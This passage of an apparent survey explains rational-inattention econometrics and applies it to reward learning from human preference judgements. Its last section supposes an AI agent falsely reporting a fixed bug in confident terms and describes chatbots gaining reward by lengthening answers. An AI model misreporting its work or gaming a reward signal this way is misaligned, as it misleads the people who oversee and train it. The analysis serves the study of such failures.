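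Suppose a screen shows two prizes, X and Y, one on the left and one on the right. With only two prizes, the observer only needs to learn which one the person prefers. If X is equally likely to be on either side, almost any choices fit some preference. She prefers X if she picks the left side more often when X is there than when Y is there, and she prefers Y if she picks the left side less often when X is there.

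The test is much stricter if X is on the left 80% of the time. Suppose she picks the left side 70% of the time when X is there and 40% of the time when Y is there. When she picks the right side, she gets X only a third of the time, so if she preferred X she should have switched to the left. When she picks the left side, she gets X 87.5% of the time, so if she preferred Y she should have switched to the right. Her choices therefore fit neither preference, and with this prior the same is true of three quarters of all possible pairs of choice frequencies.

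A person's choices can also look inconsistent and still satisfy NIAS. In another of Caplin and Martin's examples, she picks the left side 90% of the time when X is on the left and 70% of the time when Y is on the left, so she gets X 90% of the time in one layout but only 30% in the other. If the layouts are equally likely, these choices still fit a preference for X, because whichever side she picks is more likely to hold X than Y.

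### When the observer cannot link choices to states

State-dependent data are hard to collect outside the laboratory. In *Revealed Bayesian expected utility with limited data*, Rehbeck (2023) shows what an observer can learn from how often a person picks each option, without knowing the state each time. The person's choices fail Rehbeck's test if some rule for replacing her chosen options with others, possibly at random, would raise her expected utility whatever information she had that fits the data.

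For example, suppose a person bets on state A or state B and wins the same prize for either correct bet. State B occurs 30% of the time, but she bets on it 80% of the time. Even if she bet on B every time it occurred, she would win only 30/80, or 37.5%, of her bets on B. Whatever she had learned, she would have won more of those bets by choosing A instead.

Rehbeck also uses the test to put bounds on an unknown prior. Betting on B 80% of the time makes sense only if she wins at least half of those bets, so she must think B has a probability of at least 40%. By the same reasoning, she must think A has a probability of at least 10%, which means B has at most 90%. The range from 40% to 90% is wide, but the observer needs only her choice frequencies and the payoffs of the bets to find it.

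### Narrowing the range with more decision problems

Observing a person's choices in more decision problems narrows the possibilities if their utilities stay the same in all of them. For example, we can scale the stakes down, as before, by letting the first employee's choice take effect only some of the time. This shrinks both stakes but keeps their ratio the same. At full stakes she is right 75% of the time, and the ratio could be anything from 0.33 to 3. At half stakes she is right 63% of the time, and the range narrows to 0.58 to 1.73. At a tenth of the stakes she is right 53% of the time, and the range is 0.90 to 1.12.

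The employer learns most about the ratio when the employee hardly pays attention, because she then makes the most mistakes. This works because her stakes are equal. If they were unequal, she would stop reading when the stakes were low and always take the plan with the larger stake, so the employer would also have to vary the prior.

The employer cannot learn the size of the stakes in dollars from scaling. To learn that, the employer could offer the employee money to take plan B. Suppose the employer knows that the stakes are the same in both states, and call their common value $s$. The table shows what the first employee would do under her true Shannon cost. The last column uses only NIAS, so it does not depend on that cost.

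| How often plan A is better | Payment for taking plan B | What she does | What it implies about $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 dollars | Picks A in 39% of years, and is right in 91.9% of those | At least 72 dollars |
| 70% | 80 dollars | Always picks B | At most 200 dollars |
| 90% | 100 dollars | Picks A in 7% of years, and is right in 98.7% of those | At least 103 dollars |
| 90% | 105 dollars | Always picks B | At most 131 dollars |
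| 100% | 109 dollars | Always picks A | At least 109 dollars |
| 100% | 111 dollars | Always picks B | At most 111 dollars |

Each time she turns down a payment, the employer gets a lower limit on $s$. In the first row, plan A is worth $(0.919 - 0.081)\,s$ more to her on average than plan B, and she prefers that to 60 dollars. The employer gets an upper limit only when she accepts money for a plan she thinks is probably worse. In the second row, she gives up $(0.7 - 0.3)\,s$ on average for 80 dollars.

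The limits tighten as she becomes more certain of the state in advance. When she already knows which plan is better, attention doesn't affect her choice, and the payment at which she switches equals what the better plan is worth to her. In the laboratory, probability points can replace dollars, and adding a fixed cash payment as a third option would again allow comparisons between states.

The scaling method gave an attention cost of 12% of the stakes, so once the employer knows that the stakes are 110 dollars, the attention cost comes to about 13 dollars.

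### Solving the inequalities as inverse reinforcement learning

A closely related problem in machine learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. Most methods assume that the agent is maximising something, but Vikram Krishnamurthy and his co-authors at Cornell first test whether any utilities and attention cost could explain the behaviour, and then recover the ones that do.

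In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020) estimate the prior and the choice probabilities by counting, and use these to calculate the revealed posteriors. They search by computer for utilities between 0 and 1 that satisfy NIAS and NIAC, using binary variables to handle the choice of the best option after each signal. They then put these utilities into the linear inequalities for the attention costs. The method yields a set of possible utilities and costs, so any one solution the computer reports is only an example.

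Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) connect these inequalities to Afriat's test for ordinary shopping data. In their version, each problem $k$ has its own positive multiplier $\lambda_k$ on gross payoff (not the unit cost of information):

$$\lambda_k\,G_k(\bar\pi_k) - K_k \;\geq\; \lambda_k\,G_k(\bar\pi_j) - K_j \quad \text{for every pair of problems } j, k.$$

NIAC is the special case in which every multiplier is 1. Letting the multipliers vary makes the test weaker, because a unit of payoff can then be worth more in one problem than in another. For instance, Caplin and Dean's example of choices that fail NIAC passes the weaker test. In that example, a person passed up a gain of 1.25 in problem A but took a gain of 0.83 in problem B. If payoffs count for 1.5 times as much in B, the second gain is also worth 1.25, and an extra attention cost of exactly 1.25 explains both choices.

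Once the computer has found a solution, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy can also calculate a cost for strategies the person never used:

$$K(\pi) = \max_k \Big\{K_k + \lambda_k\big[\,G_k(\pi) - G_k(\bar\pi_k)\,\big]\Big\}.$$

The problems set lower limits on that cost. The formula takes the highest of these limits, so it gives the lowest cost that fits the rest of the solution.

### The YouTube study

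Hoiles and colleagues applied their method to about 140,000 YouTube videos from 25,000 channels, covering more than nine million users between April 2007 and May 2015. They treated the users who watched each group of videos as a single decision maker. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views one day after publication, which stood in for its popularity.

The "choice" was one of six types of response, measured a day later. Each type combined the video's number of comments (fewer than 100, or at least 100) with whether the response was negative, neutral or positive. The response was negative if dislikes exceeded likes by more than 25, positive if likes exceeded dislikes by more than 25, and neutral otherwise.

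They grouped the videos in two ways. In the first, a neural network sorted them into four groups by title and thumbnail, and each group contained two decision problems, gaming videos and all others. All four groups passed the test for a general attention cost, but only one passed the test that required the Shannon cost. In the second, they compared YouTube's 18 categories, such as music and news, in pairs. Of the 153 pairs, 45 passed, and these were all the pairs among ten categories that contained 90% of the videos. The other pairs came close to passing. On average, the inequalities had to be relaxed by about 0.1% of the typical size of the utilities.

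Hoiles and colleagues also estimated utilities from 80% of the data and used them to predict responses in the rest, with one prediction for popular videos and one for unpopular videos in each of nine categories. They compared the response with the highest utility to the one that most strongly indicated that level of popularity, and report an accuracy of 83%. The method correctly predicted whether there would be many comments or few in 15 of the 18 cases, but predicted the exact type of response in only five, all for popular videos. A much simpler rule, that popular videos get many comments and unpopular ones get few, would have been right in 16.

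When Hoiles and colleagues dropped the attention condition and kept only NIAS, all 18 categories passed, but the mean squared error of the predictions rose from 2.45 to 3.85. This suggests that the attention condition improves the predictions. But they measured errors by numbering the responses from 1 to 6, and always predicting response 4 would have given an error of about 1.9 in the 18 cases, which is lower than both figures.

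### Does passing the test show that commenters are inattentive?

Passing is weak evidence, mainly because the published conditions give each category its own utilities. Lipnowski and Ravid showed that an observer who assumes a known attention cost can find utilities to fit almost any choices from one menu. If utilities can differ between categories, the observer can do this separately for each one, using the same Shannon cost throughout. NIAS and NIAC then both hold, as long as every type of response that occurs is found among both popular and unpopular videos. The conditions as printed also allow every response to have the same utility, which Caplin and Dean explicitly rule out. The 108 pairs that failed must therefore have violated some further restriction in the calculations.

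Using a video's view count to stand in for the state is also a problem. In the theory, people have to make an effort to learn the state, but YouTube displays the view count on the video's page. More views also lead to more comments even if nobody pays attention to popularity, because more people have had the chance to comment.

Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. However, they find that the number of comments is roughly $0.023 \times (\text{views})^{0.88}$, which rises more slowly than the number of views. By this formula, a video with 1,000 views gets about one comment per 100 views, and a video with 100,000 views gets about 0.6 comments per 100 views. The average viewer is therefore less likely to comment on a popular video.

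Finally, each of the six responses is the combined result of many people's decisions. For example, a video gets 100 comments because many people each decided whether to write one. They may have had different tastes and paid different amounts of attention, and a group like this can pass the test even if nobody in it fits the theory.

Krishnamurthy's later work on adaptive radars avoids some of these problems. A radar is a single decision maker that engineers designed to pursue a goal, and an observer who controls the target it is tracking knows the state. But the observer still has to know the radar's utilities or assume they stay the same across problems, since otherwise almost any behaviour would pass the test.

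## Estimating both from market and platform data

A researcher with records of insurance enrolments or online jobs can't set anyone's payoffs, and rarely knows what people expected before they looked at their options. The people in the records also have different tastes, and each may have made only a few choices. Without an experimenter's control, the researcher needs *shifters*, which are observed variables that each move either payoffs or attention costs, but not both.

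### Dollars people know about and dollars they must discover

Suppose two insurance plans, A and B, charge the same premium, but each year one would reimburse an employee $4 more than the other. Each plan is equally likely to be the better one, and she can find out which only by reading the documents. An observer with her claims can later calculate what each plan would have paid. Employees like her pick plan A 88% of the time when it would pay $4 more, and 12% of the time when it would pay $4 less.

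The log odds of picking A therefore rise from −2 to 2 as its hidden advantage rises by 8 dollars, which is 0.5 per dollar. Under the logit formula for the Shannon cost, each dollar that people must discover raises the log odds by $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is 2 dollars per nat. For any two values $v$ and $v'$ of A's hidden advantage, Kristensen and Zhu show that

$$\lambda = \frac{v - v'}{\ln\frac{P_A(v)}{P_B(v)} - \ln\frac{P_A(v')}{P_B(v')}}.$$

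The base rates cancel because they are the same at both values.

A dollar she knows about beforehand has a larger effect. If plan A's premium falls by 1 dollar and the hidden payments stay the same, her choices change as follows.

| Premiums | Picks A when A pays 4 dollars more | Picks A when A pays 4 dollars less | Base rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| A costs 1 dollar less | 95% | 25% | 60% |

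The log odds rise by 0.9 in each state instead of 0.5. The dollar adds 0.5, and the other 0.4 comes from the change in her base rates. An observer who assumed she had to discover the premium would estimate $\lambda$ at 1/0.9, or about 1.11 dollars.

The extra 0.4 depends on what she expected to find. If the difference hidden in the documents had been 6 dollars instead of 4, she would have had more reason to read them, and the extra effect of the lower premium would have been only 0.12. An observer who already knows $\lambda$ can therefore learn something about her prior from how she reacts to premiums.

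### What an observer can recover when people differ

Kristensen and Zhu build a general model on this distinction. Each option's payoff is the sum of a part the chooser knows and a part she must discover. Observed characteristics can affect either part or the unit cost of information. Kristensen and Zhu ask which of these effects unlimited data would reveal.

They begin with the case where the observer sees everything that makes people differ. If people choose among at least three options, the observer can recover both the effect of the discovered characteristics and $\lambda$, after fixing a unit (for instance, by counting a dollar of reimbursement as one unit).

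The observer doesn't need to know the prior for this, and the prior can even be wrong. In the earlier example of an employee who overestimated how often plan A was better, the observer put A's advantage at 151 dollars in one state and B's at 69 dollars in the other, when both were 110. The two figures still add up to 220 dollars, so the observer was right about how much A's advantage changes between the states.

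The effect of the known characteristics is harder to recover because they also change the base rates. An observer who knows the prior can calculate how the base rates should change and correct for it. Otherwise, the observer must assume much of the form of the effect. Under those assumptions, people's reactions to the known payoffs also reveal their prior.

Much of this fails when people differ in ways the observer cannot see. Suppose half the employees have always liked plan A's insurer and half plan B's. When the plans would pay the same, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 12%, so the average share picking A is 50%. Now let A pay one dollar more than B, and let $\lambda$ be 2 dollars for everyone. The log odds of picking A rise by 0.5 in each group, but the average share rises only to 55%, which raises its log odds by 0.21. An observer who pooled the two groups would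 estimate $\lambda$ at about 4.67 dollars.

The table summarises what Kristensen and Zhu could prove in each case.

| What the observer wants to know | The observer sees all differences between people | Some differences are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of discovered characteristics | Yes, whatever the prior | Yes, whatever the prior |
| Unit cost of information | Yes, whatever the prior | Only part of how it varies, if the observer knows the rest |
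| Effect of known characteristics | Yes if the observer knows the prior, otherwise only with strong assumptions | Only with strong assumptions, including that beliefs about the hidden part are right or that the prior is close to the truth |
| The prior | Yes, once the observer knows the other three | No |

The last entry is negative because choices then depend on two unknown distributions, one of what people believe and one of how they differ. Kristensen and Zhu see little hope of separating the two without very strong restrictions.

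The model also assumes that the chooser can learn nothing about hidden payoffs from known ones, which rules out an employee who takes a low premium as a sign of poor cover. The observer also has to know which characteristics people see at once, which they must discover, and which affect the cost of information. Kristensen and Zhu know of no way to work this out from the data and leave the question open. It could matter a good deal in practice, because a regular customer may already know what a new one has to look up.

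### Choosing drug insurance in Medicare

Medicare Part D provides prescription drug insurance to Americans on Medicare, who choose among competing plans. Premiums are easy to find, but out-of-pocket costs are much harder to work out because they depend on a person's prescriptions and on each plan's deductibles and co-payments. *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice* (Brown and Jeon, 2024) uses this difference to estimate what information costs enrollees.

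If a fully informed person cares only about total cost, a dollar of premium and a dollar of expected out-of-pocket costs matter equally to her. If out-of-pocket costs are hard to learn about, she will seem to care more about premiums. Brown and Jeon assume that the two kinds of dollar are worth the same and attribute the gap to costly information. How large the gap is depends on $\lambda$ and on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of her prior about each plan's out-of-pocket cost. In the simplest version of their model, where people only want to minimise total cost, she gives a dollar of out-of-pocket costs the same weight as

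$$\frac{\ell - 1}{\ell} \text{ dollars of premium, where } \ell = \sqrt{1 + \frac{6\sigma^2}{\pi^2\lambda^2}}.$$

If $\sigma$ equals $\lambda$, the weight is 21 cents. It rises to 46 cents if $\sigma$ is twice $\lambda$, and to 69 cents if $\sigma$ is four times $\lambda$, because people read more when they have more to lose by guessing.

This formula requires both the prior and the taste shocks to follow a *Cardell distribution*. Adding a variable with this distribution to the shocks behind the logit formula gives shocks of the same kind with a wider spread, so the base rates have a simple solution. The assumption can matter. In the example with 4 hidden dollars, the employee weighed a discovered dollar at 0.5/0.9, or 56 cents of premium. With a Cardell prior of the same spread and the same $\lambda$ of 2 dollars, she would have weighed it at 33 cents. An observer who wrongly assumed the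 Cardell prior would infer from the 56 cents that $\lambda$ was about 1.10 dollars. That example is extreme because only two hidden values were possible. Brown and Jeon also simulated people with a normally distributed prior and found that their model was still a good approximation.

The model predicts that when all plans have similar out-of-pocket costs, people often find the cheapest plan just by looking at premiums. As the differences grow, people read more but at first make more mistakes, because premiums no longer reliably show which plan is cheapest. When the differences are very large, people read enough to choose well again. By contrast, an ordinary logit model with full information predicts that larger differences in cost always make people more likely to pick the cheapest plan.

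Brown and Jeon studied enrollees who had to choose a plan because they could not simply stay in their old one. They found that the stakes affected how well people chose. People with high stakes might also have different tastes, so Brown and Jeon compared the same person's choices in different years. She chose as if she had learned more in years when her stakes were higher, for example because she expected to reach the coverage gap, where plans paid less of the cost of drugs.

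In the 2023 draft of the paper, Brown and Jeon estimate that full information would be worth $412 a year to the average enrollee, with $127 from saved effort and $285 from better choices. Her average premium would rise from $570 to $642 and her out-of-pocket costs would fall from $713 to $601, so she would save only $40. Most of the $285 must therefore come from benefits that do not appear on a bill, such as lower risk and better quality. These are harder to check because their dollar values come from the same estimated model.

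They also estimate that removing the quarter of plans with the lowest average utility would be worth 55 dollars a year to each enrollee, whereas in a standard model removing options can only hurt people. About 80% of the gain comes from people having less to read. But if too many plans disappear, people with unusual needs can no longer find one that suits them, and welfare falls.

People may give out-of-pocket costs too little weight for reasons other than the effort of acquiring information. Keane, Ketcham and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Consumers’ Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, studied the same market with a logit model in which people differ both in their tastes and in how they choose. A mixture of three types described the data well. Only one type works out expected out-of-pocket costs rationally and, other things equal, tries to minimise the total cost. If the other types are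 following a habit or a rule of thumb, making information easier to acquire might not help them as much as Brown and Jeon's estimates imply.

### Promotions that inform without changing the product

Another approach is to find something that changes how easily people learn but not what they get. A display at the end of a supermarket aisle makes a brand of yoghurt easier to notice, but the yoghurt tastes the same. If shoppers already knew everything about the brands, the display should make no difference to their choices.

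Joonhwi Joo applied this idea in *Rational Inattention as an Empirical Framework for Discrete Choice and Consumer-Welfare Evaluation* (2023). According to Hanqi Wang's *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Joo used retail promotions of this kind to test rational inattention against a model of fully informed shoppers. Joo assumes a particular formula for how the cost of information varies with observed characteristics. He does not specify shoppers' prior beliefs, but proves that some prior exists under which the model's choice probabilities are optimal.

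The researcher then does not have to guess the prior, which scanner data do not include. However, the base rates become a weaker check on the model, because the researcher can suppose whatever prior fits them. The test also fails if promotions work in other ways. Shoppers might take a display as a sign of quality or popularity, or a shop might put up displays when demand for the product is already rising.

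### Learning from the wage at which people switch

Brown and Jeon could calculate the out-of-pocket costs that enrollees had to discover. Wang considers a harder case, in which people must learn their own tastes and the researcher never sees what they learn. For example, a worker may not know how tedious she will find a transcription job until she thinks about it. The researcher has no record of how tedious each worker would find the job, and so cannot compare log odds between states.

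A worker's payoff is $\alpha + \delta z + \Omega$ if she takes the job and zero if she turns it down, where $z$ is the posted wage and $\Omega$ is how well the job suits her. She knows the wage and the distribution of $\Omega$, but learning about her own $\Omega$ is costly. The researcher sees the share of workers who take the job at each wage. The researcher also sees a variable $x$, such as how clear the job description is, that changes only the cost of information.

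Suppose half the workers would accept a job for 4 dollars and the other half for 6. If information is free, the share who take it jumps from zero to one half at 4 dollars and to one at 6. Suppose instead that $\lambda$ is 1 dollar. Below about 4.57 dollars nobody takes the job, because it looks too unpromising to be worth checking. Above about 5.43 dollars everybody takes it without checking. The share rises smoothly in between.

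Wang treats this curve as the distribution of a *switch point*, the wage at which a worker switches from refusing to accepting. When information is free, the switch point is the worker's reservation wage, the lowest wage she would accept. Costly information leaves the average switch point unchanged, at 5 dollars in the example, but reduces its standard deviation from 1 dollar to 27 cents. Workers who know little about their own tastes act on the same expectations, so they switch at similar wages.

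A narrow spread could also mean that workers' tastes hardly differ. The researcher can rule this out with observations where information costs almost nothing, since the spread there comes from tastes alone. Wang measures payoffs in units that give $\Omega$ a variance of 1, and proves that

$$\delta^2\,V(x) + 2\,\delta\,\lambda(x)\,C(x) = 1.$$

Here $V(x)$ is the variance of the switch point and $C(x)$ is its covariance with the log odds of taking the job at that wage. If information is free, the second term disappears and the variance gives $\delta$. Putting that value into the equation gives $\lambda$ for every other kind of description:

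$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1 - \delta^2\,V(x)}{2\,\delta\,C(x)}.$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 1, $V$ is 0.074 and $C$ is about 0.46, so the formula gives the correct cost of 1 dollar. The researcher can then remove the effect of costly information from the curve to recover the whole distribution of tastes.

The method depends heavily on the low-cost observations. Suppose every description in the data were as hard to assess as the one in the example, but the researcher assumed it was free. The researcher would conclude that information cost nothing and that reservation wages differed by only about 27 cents. If there are only a few kinds of description, the proof requires the cost of assessing one of them to be exactly zero.

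Wang extends the argument to several jobs. When the wages of all but one job fall far enough, workers consider only that job and doing nothing, so the same formulas apply. Repeating this for each job gives everything except how tastes for different jobs are related. Wang recovers that from how often workers turn down every job.

### Jobs on Mechanical Turk

Wang applied the method to 137 job postings on Amazon Mechanical Turk from the summer of 2017. The postings fell into 35 groups, each from one requester offering similar work at different rewards. Wang sorted the descriptions by whether they specified what the worker had to do and how much work there was. For example, "Find the agent's email address; inspect up to three search results" specifies both, while "Complete a survey" specifies neither.

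The estimated cost of information was lowest when the description gave both facts. Wang then held tastes fixed and calculated what workers would do if the cost of information fell. Wage elasticity is roughly the percentage change in the share of workers who take a job when the reward rises by 1%.

| Cost of information | Share taking the job at the posted reward | Share if the reward doubles | Wage elasticity |
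|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 3.20% | 0.287 |
| Half as large | 8.90% | 9.32% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.87% | 13.21% | 0.037 |

When information about jobs is easier to get, workers are more willing to take jobs and less responsive to pay. With full information, workers who would enjoy a job take it at the posted reward, and a higher reward attracts few others. An employer who saw only the estimated elasticity of 0.287 might overestimate how much workers care about pay, because part of their response to pay comes from not knowing which jobs suit them.

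These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the change in job-taking under full information runs from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 14.9. The interval for the fall in elasticity runs from −0.50 to 1.63, so the data do not rule out that better information would make workers more responsive to pay. The intervals for all four information costs include zero.

The data also leave out how many workers saw each posting. Wang assumes this number was twenty times the number of assignments first available, so a posting with 50 assignments would have had 1,000 viewers. If the true number were half that, every share would be twice as large. The average share is also only about 3%, so the postings mostly cover the bottom of the curve, but the variance of the switch point depends on the whole curve.

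The estimated effect of pay is also hard to believe. Doubling the reward is worth only about a thousandth of the standard deviation of workers' tastes.

At least in Wang's sample, whether workers seem inattentive at all also depends on what the researcher assumes about the distribution of their tastes. When Wang repeated the estimation with a Cardell distribution, the family Brown and Jeon used, the estimated cost of information fell to zero for every kind of description. The flexible version fits the data more closely, but it has many more parameters, and Wang did not formally test one against the other.

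### When shifters and beliefs mislead

A variable that appears to change only the cost of information may also change tastes. For example, jobs with clear descriptions may involve different work from jobs with vague ones. Wang lets the average payoff differ between groups of postings, but assumes that workers' tastes vary equally widely around each average. Suppose fully informed workers disagree strongly about whether they like searching for email addresses, but feel similarly about surveys. They would switch at a narrower range of wages for surveys, and the method would give too high an estimate of the cost of information for surveys. It would be safer to compare postings for identical work where the requester rewrote only the description.

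Mistaken beliefs can look like tastes. The employee who overestimated how often plan A was better seemed to value it 41 dollars more in every state than she really did. A researcher who assumed the employee's beliefs were correct would report a fixed liking for plan A and might advise the insurer behind plan B to improve its product, when the insurer only needed to correct her belief. Kristensen and Zhu prove that small errors in beliefs need not prevent a researcher from recovering the effect of known characteristics. But market records alone seldom show whether the errors are small, so the researcher may have to ask people what they expect.

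Options that nobody chooses cause a different problem. In the example with 4 hidden dollars, the employee stops reading and always takes the cheaper plan once the premiums differ by more than about 2.65 dollars. If $\lambda$ were 4 dollars instead of 2, she would stop at about 1.74 dollars. Once she stops reading, her choices no longer change with the hidden payments, so they reveal almost nothing more about $\lambda$ or her tastes. Market data also make it hard to tell an option that people rejected from one they never saw, such as a job posting on the tenth page of results.

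### Leaving the information unrestricted

A researcher who doubts these assumptions can make fewer of them and accept a range of estimates. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, assume only that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best option given what they know. They assume nothing about how people get information or what it costs, so people may know everything, nothing, or anything in between, and may differ from one another.

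Gualdani and Sinha test which utilities fit the data by imagining a mediator who knows the state and recommends an option to each person. A set of utilities fits if some pattern of recommendations meets three conditions: it agrees with the prior, nobody would gain by ignoring the advice, and the recommended options match the observed choices. The second condition is closely related to NIAS. All three are linear in the probabilities of the recommendations, so a computer can check each candidate quickly. The researcher still has to assume a form for the utilities and the prior, but does not need to observe the state.

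Gualdani and Sinha tested the method on simulated people. Some knew their own tastes perfectly, while others had learned nothing about part of their tastes. The true effect of an observed characteristic was 1.6.

| Share who are fully informed | Estimate if the researcher assumes that everyone is | Range without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.42 | 0.4 to infinity |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.5 to 2.7 |
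| 100% | 1.60 | 0 to 2.2 |

The wrong assumption more than doubles the estimate in the first row. People who don't know their own tastes rely on what they can see, so the observed characteristic seems to matter more to them than it does. The same thing happens in Wang's model, where uninformed workers all switch at similar wages.

The ranges contain the true value each time, but they are wide. Even when everyone is fully informed, a researcher who does not assume this cannot rule out that the characteristic has no effect. In simulated choices of insurance deductibles, the method revealed almost nothing about how much people disliked risk. When some people had private information about whether they would have an accident and others had none, the ranges for both risk aversion parameters ran from zero to infinity. When nobody had private information, the method ruled out some values of one parameter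 but none of the other.

Gualdani and Sinha also studied survey data on the 2017 British general election. They assumed that voters knew how close each party was to their own views on a few popular issues, but might not have known about the candidates' qualities or the parties' positions on more technical questions. Several conclusions about voters' preferences seemed clear if everyone was assumed to be fully informed, or fully uninformed, but became ambiguous without either assumption. Gualdani and Sinha still found that if voters were fully informed, they would be less likely to abstain, and the Conservatives and Labour would lose votes.

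## Learning rewards from inattentive people

Developers who train AI systems on human judgements have much the same problem as the employer. To improve a chatbot, they commonly show a person a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every answer a score, to many thousands of these judgements, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a separate reward model but assumes the same link between scores and judgements. The annotators who judge the answers have limited time, so the scores depend partly on what the annotators happened to notice.

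### The standard rule as a special case

Most reward models use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, an annotator prefers the first with probability

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \ln\frac{P_1}{P_2} = r_1 - r_2.$$

The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely. If annotators prefer the first answer 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is 1, and if they split evenly, it is zero.

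With two options, the inattention formula for the Shannon cost is

$$\ln\frac{P_1(\omega)}{P_2(\omega)} = \ln\frac{P_1}{P_2} + \frac{v_1(\omega) - v_2(\omega)}{\lambda}.$$

Here the state $\omega$ is everything about the two answers that bears on which is better, and the annotator must read them to learn it. The formula becomes the Bradley–Terry rule if the base rates are equal, so that the first term on the right is zero, and if $\lambda$ is the same in every comparison, so that it only sets the unit of reward. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) works out what goes wrong when either condition fails. Xing treats the formula as an approximation and lets the first term, which he calls the default, also include the effects of layout and order.

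The same rule can describe annotators who understand both answers perfectly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that each annotator's evaluation differs from the true reward by a random amount. A 62% majority could therefore mean either that annotators found the answers hard to judge or that they judged them easily and disagreed.

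### Rewards for what is easy to notice

An annotator can see at a glance which answer is longer, but has to work to find a factual mistake. If longer answers have usually been better in her experience, she will favor the longer one before she reads either. Suppose her base rate for the longer answer is 73%, so that the default is 1. When the two answers are equally good, she still picks the longer one 73% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives it an extra reward of 1. When the shorter answer is better by half a unit (with $\lambda$ equal to 1), she picks the longer one 62% of the time, and the reward model ranks the worse answer first.

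Her habit saves effort and does little harm as long as longer answers tend to be better. But a chatbot trained on her judgements can make its answers longer without making them better. Xing cites earlier research in which reward models learned from such judgements to score longer answers higher.

The insurance example with 4 hidden dollars contained the same error. A reward model fitted to the employee's choices would value a dollar of premium, which she could see, the same as $1.80 that she had to discover.

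A good fit does not rule this error out. If every answer has a fixed pull $b_i$ on annotators, and the default is the difference between the two pulls, then the rewards

$$r_i = \frac{v_i}{\lambda} + b_i$$

fit the judgements perfectly. The pull of length, layout or a confident tone then becomes part of the reward.

### Some comparisons are harder than others

Unequal values of $\lambda$ distort the gaps between estimated rewards even if annotators have no defaults. Suppose one answer is better than another by 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, annotators pick the better answer 88% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives a gap of 2. If $\lambda$ is 2, they pick it 62% of the time, and the rule gives a gap of 0.5. A spelling mistake that everyone sees can therefore lower an answer's estimated reward more than a serious error that few people find.

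Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Annotators split almost evenly in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry rule treats both as small differences in value.

Xing also gives an example in which this changes the ranking of three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The table shows one version of the example.

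| Pair | True gap | $\lambda$ | Annotators who pick the better answer | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 60% | 0.4 |
| A and C | 2 | 5 | 60% | 0.4 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 2.0 |

The majority is right about every pair. But if the developer collects the same number of judgements on each, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C by a wide margin, while A's wins are narrow.

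No set of scores could fit these judgements exactly, because they fail Lipnowski and Ravid's cycle test: 0.4 + 2.0 is not 0.4.

Xing applied the same test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Without ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and the difference is statistically significant. However, the misfit was small, and pooling votes across many people and prompts can create cycles even if everyone is fully attentive. The test also cannot detect the first error, because a fixed pull towards longer answers creates no cycles.

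Hidden differences also make judgements much less informative. Suppose one answer is better by 1, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of misidentifying the better answer, whichever one it is. By Xing's bound, the developer needs at least 4 judgements if $\lambda$ is 1 and at least 325 if $\lambda$ is 10.

If annotators see only part of what a system did, no number of judgements is enough to recover what they want. Suppose two AI agents each report that they have fixed a bug, but only one has, and annotators read the reports without access to the code. For the part they cannot see, $\lambda$ is effectively infinite, so their choices depend on the default alone. If the false report sounds more confident, they will prefer it, and collecting more judgements will make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

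### When errors leave the ranking intact

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly. For example, a chatbot that drafts ten answers and shows the one with the highest score will show the same answer however large the gaps between scores are. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any reward with the right ranking, used in the standard form of training, leads to better answers on average than the chatbot gave before.

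Random errors usually leave the ranking intact. If annotators get 20% of their judgements backwards, regardless of what the answers contain, an 88% majority shrinks to 73% and a 62% majority to 57%, but the majority still favours the same answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found error rates above 20% in many sets of preference data. Nishimori and colleagues show that the ranking can stay intact even when errors are more common in one direction. Swapping the positions of the two answers reverses the label, so errors that favour one position average out.

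These results assume that the error rate is below one half and does not depend on what the answers contain. They also assume that the majority would be right without errors and that the data cover every pair of answers. An annotator who favours longer answers makes most of her mistakes on pairs where the shorter answer is better, so her error rate does depend on what the answers contain.

Hidden differences also break a similar assumption by Sun and colleagues, that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the gap is larger. In the example with three answers, annotators are right 60% of the time when the gap is 2 and 88% of the time when it is 1. A developer who chose the ranking that agrees with the most majorities would still get the order right. But Sun and colleagues note that developers usually collect only one judgement on each pair, so there are no majorities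 to count, and the reward model has to generalise from similar answers.

Even the right ranking guarantees only some improvement. Standard training also penalises a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, so the sizes of the gaps in reward determine which improvements are worth the penalty.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

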